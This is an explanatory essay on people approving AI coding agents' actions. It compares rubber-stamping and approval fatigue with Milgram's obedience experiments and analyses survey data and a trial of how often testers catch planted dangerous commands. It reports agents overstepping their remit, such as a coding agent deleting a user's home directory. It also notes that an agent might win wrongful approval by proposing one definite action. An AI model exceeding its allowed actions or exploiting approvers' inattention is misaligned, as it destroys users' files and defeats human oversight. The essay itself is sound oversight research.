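# Authority cues and rubber-stamping when people approve AI agents' actions

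## Approval prompts and the obedience question

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Many agents stop before certain actions and ask a person to allow or deny them. The request is an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the approver. Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on approvers. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight now falls almost entirely on users.

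Approvers sometimes allow actions that they should have refused. One reason may be that people go along with whoever seems entitled to give instructions, as the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s suggest. Or the approver may not have read the prompt, or may have read it and been unable to tell what the action would do. These problems need different fixes. Someone who has stopped reading prompts probably needs fewer of them, and would gain little from training in resisting authority.

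### What the approver sees

Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, are the dominant kind of agent working directly on people's own machines. Each is built around a large language model, which produces only text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to actions. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured request to use one. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. A session can run to hundreds of rounds. Because these requests pass through the harness, it can hold one back and ask a person first. A checkpoint is any point at which an action must pass a check, by a person or a machine, before it runs.

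Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical case. Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes; yes, with no further prompts for commands of that form; yes, with a switch to auto mode; or no. In auto mode, a model takes over most of the checking from the person and can allow, block or escalate actions. Three of the four answers let the command run, and two of those also reduce later prompts. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder's contents, mostly run without a prompt.

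Now take a request to delete files. In December 2025 the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) posted the command with which Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

Here `rm` deletes, `-r` includes everything inside a folder, and `-f` turns off the computer's own requests for confirmation. The first three items look like project folders that an agent might reasonably clear away. The last item, `~/`, means the user's entire home directory, which holds personal documents and most other files. Willison does not say whether the user saw a prompt. If one appeared with the description "Remove old test and planning folders", the evidence against the request would have been on the screen, in the last two characters of the line.

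For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They point to two things an approver should assess, which are what the operation would do and whether it fits the task that the developer delegated. The approver is well placed to judge the fit, since nobody knows the task better. Judging the consequences is harder. Mitchell and colleagues note that a competent approver has to anticipate unintended outcomes, follow a plan of many steps and remember what the agent has already done, and they argue that current interfaces do not support this work. An approver who allows a request without making a judgment that could have ended in refusal is rubber-stamping, which adds no safety even when the request is harmless.

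Checking an agent's actions afterwards is a poor substitute for checking them beforehand. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, and in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover from the damage.

### Counting the errors

A compliance error is approving or carrying out a request that should have been refused, and a false refusal is refusing one that should have been approved. The catch rate is the share of bad requests that a checkpoint stops.

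An approver who denies every request has a catch rate of 100%, so a catch rate means little without the rate of false refusals. The overall approval rate is even less informative. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. An approver who denies exactly those 30 has a catch rate of 100%, while one who denies 30 at random catches about one bad request on average (3%) and refuses about 29 good ones, yet both approve 97% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the same approval rate for Claude Code's prompts.

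Surveys measure how approvers think they behave. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, from reading sensitive files to running destructive commands. About 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the figure was 61%. These respondents were admitting to something close to rubber-stamping, but not necessarily to compliance errors, since many of the requests they approved this way may have been fine.

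### Milgram's procedure

For his first published obedience experiment, *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory. An experimenter in a grey technician's coat ran each session. A rigged draw always made the volunteer the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner", who sat strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on one wrist. Each time the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches on a shock generator, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and was silent after that. When a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods in a fixed order. The first politely asked the teacher to carry on, the second said that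 the experiment required it, the third called it absolutely essential, and the fourth was "You have no other choice, you must go on". A teacher who still refused after the fourth prod was free to stop. Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts, and the other 14 stopped between 300 and 375.

Fourteen Yale psychology students, given a description of the set-up, had predicted on average that about 1% would reach the end. The proportion rose and fell in Milgram's later variations. In the original version, the teachers believed the shocks were very painful, and when asked afterwards they rated the last few at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Many sweated, trembled or stuttered, and some denounced the experiment as senseless while they carried on with it. The experimenter could not punish anyone who walked out.

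Some of this applies to approval prompts. Milgram thought it mattered that the experiment had an apparently worthy purpose, that the teacher could assume the experimenter understood it better, and that there was little time to reflect. A developer halfway through a task that an agent seems to be handling well is in a similar position. The experimenter also had a stock reply for teachers who worried about injury, which was that the shocks were painful but caused no permanent tissue damage. A confident description above a dangerous command could reassure a developer in the same way.

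The differences matter at least as much. Milgram required teachers to announce each voltage aloud before pressing the switch, and the switches carried labels such as "Danger: Severe Shock". This made the escalation very hard to miss and fairly easy to understand, so teachers who went wrong did so mainly by yielding to the experimenter. People approving an agent's action may also fail to notice or understand it, because they need not read anything aloud and the command may carry no warning that an ordinary person could follow. Refusing is also easier. Nobody tells the approver that there is no other choice, as Milgram's experimenter told teachers who resisted. In Claude Code, a plain "no" normally stops the agent's turn, and a "no" with a comment passes the reason to the agent, which continues working.

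### Deference, inattention and comprehension

In a deference failure, the approver sees or suspects the problem but yields to the requester. For example, the approver notices the `~/` in the deletion command and questions it, but presses yes because, according to the description, the team lead has signed off. The claimed sign-off is an authority cue, a feature of a request that suggests the requester has a right to compliance or knows better. Rank, expertise or confidence can have the same effect.

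If approvers are deferring, we would expect them to hesitate, perhaps question the agent, and be able to say afterwards what looked wrong. We would also expect their error rate to change when the same command appears to come from a different requester, and to fall when somebody else objects, since an objection makes refusal look possible. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they were more likely to grant a request when they trusted the tool or its vendor. This alone is weak evidence of deference, because a good track record is a sensible reason to expect the next request to be good, and the question did not concern requests that already looked harmful.

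In an inattention failure, the approver does not notice the problem at all and could not say a minute later that the command named the home directory. The approver feels no hesitation or discomfort, and in a pure case the requester's standing makes no difference. The number of earlier prompts, and how few of them were bad, should matter instead, because people respond less and less to a signal that repeats without consequence. This is called habituation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for the form it takes in users who click "approve" all day. Review times can help expose inattention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether they shrink while the approval rate holds steady, or fail to lengthen as the agent's operations become more complex. An inattentive approver, unlike a deferential one, should not slow down at `~/`.

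Many approvers report being inattentive. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, but 33.6% said they skimmed, 20.6% approved by default, and a third had grown less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. In Anthropic's trial of human approvers, the catch rate also fell as approvers saw more prompts within a session, as we would expect if they were paying less attention.

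General awareness of danger does not seem to prevent rubber-stamping. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests without close review. The survey cannot establish what causes the gap, but it suggests that people can know agents do harm without inspecting the request on the screen. Approval is a sign of deference only when the person is aware of the particular harm in the request.

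In a comprehension failure, the approver reads the prompt but cannot tell what the action would do. Someone who doesn't know that `~` means the home directory can read the command carefully and see nothing wrong. The test is to state the consequence in plain words, such as "This will delete your entire home directory, including files outside this project." This should prevent most comprehension failures. It should help deferential approvers less, because they already had some idea of the consequence, and inattentive approvers may skip it with the rest of the prompt.

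Zhong and colleagues identified uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of their 290 reports, because the prompts showed commands but not their effects. Even an expert could not judge some of these prompts. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and plain wording doesn't help until a person or tool has worked out what that code does. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had set up automatic approval, which removes the approver's judgment altogether. The study has no category for users who saw the danger and approved the action anyway. Its absence is some evidence against deference, but it is weak, since few people would post publicly that they had a bad feeling and clicked yes.

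Asking approvers to state what a given command would do is a better test of understanding than asking whether they understood. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents claimed full understanding of their agents' behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees, who had more room to explain themselves, described partial understanding or none.

These kinds of failure can also combine. An authority cue may make people check less carefully, so that an approver who trusts the vendor never reads as far as `~/`. The error then depends on who asked, as it would in a case of deference, but because the approver noticed nothing, the definitions used here class it as an inattention failure with an authority cue among its causes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, can work in this way, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired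 overseer may accept an agent's rationale merely because it is fluent. Poor comprehension can also lead to deference, since a person who half suspects a command but cannot parse it has little to go on except the requester's apparent competence.

A higher approval rate for authoritative-looking requests does not by itself prove obedience in Milgram's sense. An experiment would have to vary the authority cue and the danger separately, then establish what the approvers had noticed. If the cue produces extra errors mainly among people who can describe the danger, they deferred to authority. If it shortens reading times and leaves people unable to say what they approved, it discouraged them from checking the request. Approvers' later accounts are imperfect evidence, because people who learn the outcome may report doubts they never had or deny real ones out of embarrassment. Pauses and questions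 recorded during the task are less open to this distortion.

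## How often people catch a dangerous agent action

In August 2026 Anthropic published a trial that directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no harm.

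Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the other 910 approved it. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The catch rate also depended on when the command appeared. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is less certain than the overall result because Anthropic does not report how many testers were in the later group. If there were 100, five refusals would fit a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless Anthropic chose the moment at random, the later group may have been made up of the testers who clicked through prompts fastest.

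The average catch rate of 13.6% therefore depends partly on how long the vendor's sessions ran. A developer late in a long session may catch closer to 5% of dangerous actions.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's usage figures cover approvals of every kind, because nobody has labelled the dangerous requests in ordinary use. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March 2026. The company takes the newer figure as a sign that many users approve prompts without thinking, but it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, the figure is weak evidence, because users who read each prompt carefully would also approve most of them.

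If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an approver with perfect judgment refuses only that one and approves 99.9% of requests. Someone who approves everything without looking has an approval rate just 0.1 percentage points higher. Both approve a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do.

More generally, let *b* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses. Then:

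approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

When *b* is 0.001, the term containing the catch rate can never exceed 0.001, so nearly everything depends on *f*. Take two approvers who each answer 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The careful one catches 90% of the dangerous requests, and the careless one does only as well as Anthropic's testers. Both can still end up with an approval rate of 97%:

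| | Careful approver | Careless approver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 90 | 14 |
| Dangerous requests allowed | 10 | 86 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2,910 | 2,986 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Anthropic says that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 100 decisions a day, the careless approver would let a dangerous action through about once every 12 working days, and the careful one about once every 100 working days.

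On the same assumption, at least 29 of every 30 refusals are of requests that were not dangerous. Many of these refusals are probably still sensible, because people also stop agents that are going the wrong way. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% said they did when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users who refuse 3% of requests are presumably reading at least some of them. But 3% is an average that could combine a few people who refuse often with many who never do.

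An approval rate alone proves that approvers made mistakes only if more requests deserve refusal than people refuse. If 5% of prompts were dangerous, a 97% approval rate would mean that people approved at least two-fifths of the dangerous ones. The true share is probably much lower. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on the company's models. A model classed 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, a category that includes ordinary acts such as emailing a customer. Claude Code's prompts may be somewhat riskier, because most read-only commands run without a prompt. Even so, the share of dangerous prompts would have to be several times higher than 0.8% before the 97% approval rate alone proved that people had made mistakes.

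The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. If dangerous requests are rare, nearly all of the drop in refusals came from harmless ones. Users may have become careless, or the agent may have become better at proposing what they wanted. The fall in the catch rate during the trial is better evidence of waning attention than any approval rate.

Claude Code also shows users plans for approval, and they reject 39% of them. Anthropic attributes the contrast with commands to a difference in scrutiny, but plans and commands also give people different things to object to. A user can reject a safe plan because another approach would be better, but has little reason to reject a command to run the tests. The 39% rate is better evidence about obedience than about scrutiny, because it shows that users are not generally afraid to say no to the agent. They could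 still defer to it on commands, where it may seem to know more than they do.

### Switching the prompts off

Many users have removed some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any Python command. The company regards such rules as practically equivalent to allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with their own rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

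The 97% figure excludes these people whenever they work without prompts, and they may well be the users who found the prompts least worth reading. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across sessions, and approvers in the three-quarters of sessions that start with prompts on do as well as the testers did, people would stop only about 10% of dangerous requests. Relaxing the prompts is not always reckless. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention because the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.

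In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, so more automatic approval need not mean less oversight.

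This plausibly describes how experienced developers work, but Anthropic itself offers other explanations. Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so some of the shift may only be users changing a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The interruptions may also prevent few dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The other common reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the listed reasons is specifically about danger. Interrupting also works poorly against quick, irreversible actions, and someone watching the agent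 delete a home directory would probably be too late to stop it.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who delegate more to agents make up for it elsewhere. They compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in each kind of work with how often those developers approved each type of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 pairings, more autonomy went with less careful approval, and developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use safeguards more. The data are self-reported, but they count against the more comforting reading of Anthropic's figures.

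A similar drift appears in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that as people gained experience reviewing code changes proposed by AI agents, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and their requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. As with the prompts, better proposals could explain some of this.

### How far to trust the trial

A low human catch rate helps Anthropic sell auto mode, its automated alternative to human approval. It published the trial in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several of its plans. The same announcement advertises that auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption and that business customers who use it propose about 25% more code changes. Anthropic chose the commands, the testers' environment and the comparison. It does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the danger was.

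Anthropic has published some statements that run against its commercial interest. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and in August it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers). The trial measured how well typical approvers do, so it does not show how often someone who is really trying would catch a dangerous action.

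Outside commentators have mostly questioned the claims about auto mode and accepted the result for people. Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, wrote the day after the announcement that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that constant approvals clearly would not keep people safe. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), disputed those claims later that month. A separate trial with 113 participants, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, gives some support to the human result, because people had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped an agent's remit.

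A bigger problem is that the testers had no project of their own at stake. Approving a deletion is much less foolish in a disposable environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated setting, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Some testers may also have reasonably assumed that the organisers would not let them do real damage. All this would make the trial's catch rate too low an estimate for people working on their own machines. Knowing they were being evaluated should have raised the catch rate, although a tester who thought the study was about coding may have concentrated on finishing the code.

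Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 for harm, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. This suggests that people also let serious damage through when the project is real. The figure is not a catch rate, because it leaves out everything that users refused, and flagged sessions are presumably worse than average.

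Practitioners report checking more carefully than the 13.6% figure suggests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. Wu and colleagues found that the share of developers who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If people are as careful as they report, most should at least look properly at a dangerous command. The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, but people probably also overestimate how closely they check, especially when the checks take a second or two and they don't remember them.

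The test was stronger because the testers didn't know its purpose. People who know that a dangerous command is coming will look for it, so the result would measure their vigilance under test conditions. An online game gives some idea of the difference. In scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, players have 60 seconds to allow or deny a series of agent commands, and they know that some are threats. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. The implied catch rate of about 67% is roughly five times that of Anthropic's testers, despite the time limit.

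The comparison is loose because the players chose to take part, the commands were different, and threats were probably far more common than in real work. Players also refused too many harmless commands, which matters little in a game but would waste a lot of time over a working day. Still, a gap this large suggests that many people can spot a dangerous command when they look for one, but don't look for them in ordinary work.

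Each tester saw only one dangerous command, which kept them from learning to expect more. But this design doesn't show whether about one person in seven reliably catches such commands or everyone catches them about one time in seven. If some people are reliably good at this, a company could find them and give them the riskiest approvals. If everyone's attention drifts, choosing the right people would achieve little, but a second reviewer would have a fair chance of catching what the first missed.

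Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so it is hard to know how many of the 143 refusals were responses to danger. If testers refused ordinary prompts as often as Claude Code's users do, about 3% of the time, the early catch rate of 17% means a fair number of testers recognised something wrong. The later rate of 5% would be barely higher than if they had refused prompts at random.

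### Which failure the testers made

The vendor recorded whether each tester approved the planted command. Anthropic does not report how long testers looked at the command or what they could say about it afterwards, so readers can't tell whether each of the 910 approvals came from deference, inattention or poor comprehension.

Failure to understand the command cannot alone explain why the catch rate fell over a session, because people do not forget what a command means after 50 prompts. Inattention fits the decline better. But the decline accounts for only a small part of the errors, because about 83% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session also approved it. Fatigue from the session probably doesn't explain most of those early approvals. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking yes from their everyday work, or may never have treated the prompts as part of the job.

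Some testers may not have understood the command. Anthropic calls it clearly dangerous, which presumably means clear to someone who reads shell commands fluently, and it is uncertain how many testers did. The announcement describes them as professional testers, while the caption to its chart, as Willison reproduces it, calls them developers. The game suggests that people can fail to understand a command even when they are looking for danger. The command players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which starts a script stored in the project. Two-thirds of players approved it, although the malicious script was shown just above the prompt. They may not have read the script, or may have read it without understanding what it did.

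Deference is the hardest to assess, because the trial did not vary who was asking or how confidently. The results don't distinguish a tester who saw the danger but trusted the agent from one who never read the line. The fall over a session could also reflect deference, since 50 harmless requests in a row give a person some reason to trust the agent over a passing doubt.

One trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, randomly assigned which of two options an agent favoured. The 50 data analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, but both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a compliance error.

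## What raised and lowered obedience in Milgram's experiments

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment, most with 40 participants and some with 20. He varied how close the learner was, who else was in the room and, unlike Anthropic, who gave the orders. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of these versions, leaving out two in which going on to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 people in the 21 versions, 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts. The rate in single versions ranged from 2.5% to 92.5%, so the famous figure of about two-thirds applies to a particular setup and is a poor guide to how obedient people are in general.

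*Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes how Milgram adjusted his procedure in pilot studies because he wanted a striking first result. In one pilot, the teachers could neither see nor hear the learner, and nearly all of them continued to the highest shock. That left no room to measure differences in obedience, so Milgram added the learner's pounding on the wall. Of all his set-ups, the pilot without the pounding may be the closest to an approval prompt, where anyone the action would harm is usually out of sight and silent.

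### The conditions compared

Most of Milgram's conditions build on a version in which the teacher can hear the learner protest from the next room. That version is the baseline here.

| Condition | Went to 450 volts | Rough counterpart at an approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Another person presses the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | The approver says yes and the agent does the rest |
| Baseline | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | The agent proposes one definite action, and there are signs of harm |
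| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) | The approver sees exactly who or what the action would damage |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | Nobody is waiting for the answer |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 (20%) | The agent recommends the action and an automated reviewer objects |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) | Two colleagues have already turned the request down |
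| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | The agent lists options and recommends none |

The right-hand column is an analogy. Milgram's teachers dealt with a person who could argue back, while approvers usually read a few lines of text, so the percentages are better used to suggest what to test than to predict how often approvers would say yes.

Obedience was highest when the participant only read out the word pairs and an accomplice pressed the switches. None of the ten social psychology textbooks that Haslam and colleagues checked mentioned this condition. The result is worrying for approval prompts, because approvers don't carry out the action themselves either. But Milgram's participants may have felt that the shocks would continue without them, whereas an approver who says no normally stops the action. We expect the effect to be weaker in approvers who understand that the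 action needs their approval.

The lowest rate came when the experimenter let the teacher choose the shock level. Nobody told the teacher to go higher, so this condition is more useful as a control than as a measure of obedience. When free to choose, 39 out of 40 people never reached the top switch, so the people who reached it in other conditions were probably not doing what they would have chosen. Similarly, hardly any developer would type a command to delete their own home directory, but they might approve one that an agent proposes.

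Obedience also fell as the learner came closer. It was 62.5% with the learner in the next room, 40% with both people in the same room and 30% when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand to the shock plate. When the learner was the teacher's friend or relative, only 3 of 20 people (15%) continued to the maximum shock. The counterpart in AI approvals would be an approver whose own files, or a colleague's, are at risk.

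Obedience fell much more when other people objected than it rose when they encouraged it. It dropped from 62.5% to 10% when two accomplices posing as fellow teachers refused to go on, but rose only to 72.5% when two accomplices urged the participant to obey. The difference is partly because a rate of 62.5% has more room to fall than to rise. It still suggests that a visible objection, for example from a second reviewer, could prevent more compliance errors than an extra endorsement would cause.

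### Estimating the effect of each factor

Comparing conditions two at a time wastes information, and several conditions differ from the baseline in more than one way. Haslam and colleagues therefore coded each condition on 14 factors and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of going to 450 volts while holding the others fixed. The odds are the number of people who continue divided by the number who stop. For the baseline they are 25 to 15, or about 1.67. The model has this form:

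log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *B*₁*x*₁ + *B*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of going to 450 volts and *a* is a constant. Each *x* is 1 if the condition has a certain feature and 0 if not, except for closeness to the learner, which runs from 0 to 3. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, a feature with coefficient *B* multiplies the odds by exp(*B*).

For the indirect role, in which someone else presses the switches, *B* is 2.22, so the baseline odds of obedience, 1.67, are multiplied by exp(2.22), or about 9.2. The result is odds of about 15.3, which is a probability of 94%, close to the 92.5% that Milgram observed. For two refusing peers, *B* is −2.49, which cuts the odds to about a twelfth and lowers the obedience rate from 62.5% to about 12%. The largest coefficient in magnitude, −2.79, is for the absence of explicit direction, which cuts the odds to about a sixteenth.

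Eight of the 14 factors had statistically reliable effects. Some concerned the experimenter, such as whether he gave explicit directions and stayed in the room. Others concerned the learner, such as how near he was and whether the teacher knew him. The experimenter factors and the learner factors predicted obedience about equally well, so a theory that considers only authority leaves out roughly half of what Milgram's variations showed.

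These estimates are less certain than they look. Seven of the 14 factors, including four of the eight reliable ones, rest on a single condition each, so the model can't separate their effects from those of anything else unusual about that condition. In the version with friends and relatives, for instance, the learners were amateurs whom Milgram's team had quickly coached in how to react, so their acting, as well as the relationship, may have affected the result. The samples are also small. Given its standard error, the estimate for the indirect role is compatible with an effect of about 2.5 to 34 times the odds, and 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 42%.

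At Yale, Milgram twice ran a version in which the learner mentions heart trouble, changing only the actors the second time. In the first run 26 of 40 people went to the end, and in the second 20 of 40 did. A difference of 15 percentage points between versions can therefore come from a change of actors or from chance.

When Milgram repeated the heart-trouble version in a dingy office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, 19 of 40 people (47.5%) went to the end. That was only one fewer than in the second Yale run, and the regression found no reliable effect of the setting. Both results cast doubt on the claim that Yale's prestige made people obey, which textbooks often base on a comparison between Bridgeport and the higher rate at Yale. A moderate effect is still possible, since the odds of obedience in Bridgeport could have been anything from a third of those at Yale to nearly one and a half times as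 high. By analogy, a well-known vendor's name above a prompt might matter less than one would guess.

The result for the experimenter's legitimacy is even more surprising. In one condition, the experimenter was called away and put another apparent volunteer, actually an accomplice, in charge of choosing the shock levels. Although this person had no credentials, 11 of 20 participants (55%) continued to the highest shock. When the accomplice only suggested the levels and participants were free to decide, 4 of 20 did. In the regression, orders from a peer were associated with higher obedience than orders from a researcher. Haslam and colleagues warn that this may be unreliable, because the experimenter was also absent in the two conditions with a peer in charge and the model may not be able to separate the effects.

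Even so, the comparison suggests that a clear instruction may matter more than the rank of whoever gives it. If so, an agent might obtain a wrongful approval just by proposing one definite action, without claiming a manager's sign-off. An experiment could test this by giving some approvers a single proposed command and others a choice of commands, with and without the claimed sign-off.

The experimenter also became more insistent over time. Russell reports that the psychologist Gina Perry, a co-author of the synthesis, found through archival research that the experimenter stopped after the fourth prod in early conditions but kept going in later ones. He told one woman 26 times to continue. Milgram numbered the conditions in the order he ran them, so differences in obedience between low- and high-numbered conditions may partly reflect how hard the experimenter pushed.

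### A refusing model and a sense of responsibility

In Milgram's experiments, obedience nearly disappeared when two peers refused to go on. The psychologist Jerry Burger tested a weaker form of this in a replication published in 2009, which ended at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In one version, participants first saw another person refuse and suffer no bad consequences. Econlib (2017) quotes Burger's conclusion that this "had no apparent effect on obedience levels".

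One objector may have less influence than two. The early cut-off could also have hidden an effect that would have appeared later, when the learner's distress was worse. Or Milgram's result, which rests on 40 people, may have been unusually strong. Whichever explanation is right, Milgram's figures are weak grounds for assuming that a single recorded objection would make approvers refuse.

A more recent experiment tested whether people obey less when they have some responsibility for the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) point out in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that Milgram's "teacher" only tests and punishes, and never teaches. They recruited 80 people in Poland. Half spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables, while for the other half, the learner studied alone. Everyone then went through Milgram's procedure up to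 the tenth switch, at 150 volts.

Nine of the 40 participants who had taught refused at some point, compared with four of the 40 who had not. The odds of refusing were 2.6 times as high after teaching, but the 95% confidence interval (0.73 to 9.32) includes no effect. The experimenter had to prod participants more often if they had taught, and this difference was statistically significant but small (a median of 0.5 prods against 0). Grzyb and Dolinski overstate the result when they write that the few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" what people did next. One of their own analyses favoured no difference in refusals by about seven to one, although they regard it as inconclusive. For approvers, these results support at most the hypothesis that people who helped to build what a command would destroy may hesitate more before allowing it, but may still allow it.

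The overall rate of obedience in this experiment is more informative than the difference between the groups. The researchers told participants at least three times, including in writing, that they could stop at any time and keep their payment, but 67 of the 80 still pressed all ten switches. Knowing that they may refuse is evidently not enough to make people refuse, so a "no" button alone cannot be relied on either.

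### Acting as an instrument

Researchers still disagree about why people continued, and their explanations lead to different expectations about someone who can refuse an agent with one click. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023) list four typical ingredients of obedience: a legitimate authority, a demand that the person perceives as immoral, a feeling of conflict, and a decision to resolve that conflict by complying. By this standard, an approver who feels no doubt about allowing a dangerous command is not obeying, because they have no conflict to resolve.

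In his 1974 book, Milgram explained obedience by proposing that people can slip from acting on their own judgment into an "agentic state" (a term unrelated to AI agents). In this state, they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for the result. The very high rate of obedience among participants who left the switches to someone else fits this account, since they had even less reason to feel responsible.

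Participants' own ratings fit Milgram's theory less well. Afterwards, they divided responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had refused to go on put most of it on themselves, as the theory would suggest. But those who had gone to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they took themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's account, reply that people made these ratings after the event, when guilt may have set in, and might have felt differently while giving the shocks. That is a fair reply, but the theory still lacks support from participants' own ratings, which would have been the most welcome evidence for it.

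Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) raise a further objection in *Shock Treatment* (this is Alexander Haslam; Nick Haslam led the synthesis). They note that only the fourth prod, which told teachers they had no choice, is plainly an order, and it was the one that failed. To study this without traumatising anyone, they had 14 professional actors develop characters and go through a reconstruction of Milgram's procedure in character, without knowing its details in advance. All of them went to at least 195 volts. Ten heard the fourth prod, and nine of those, including one who said "Everybody's got a choice, mate," stopped at once.

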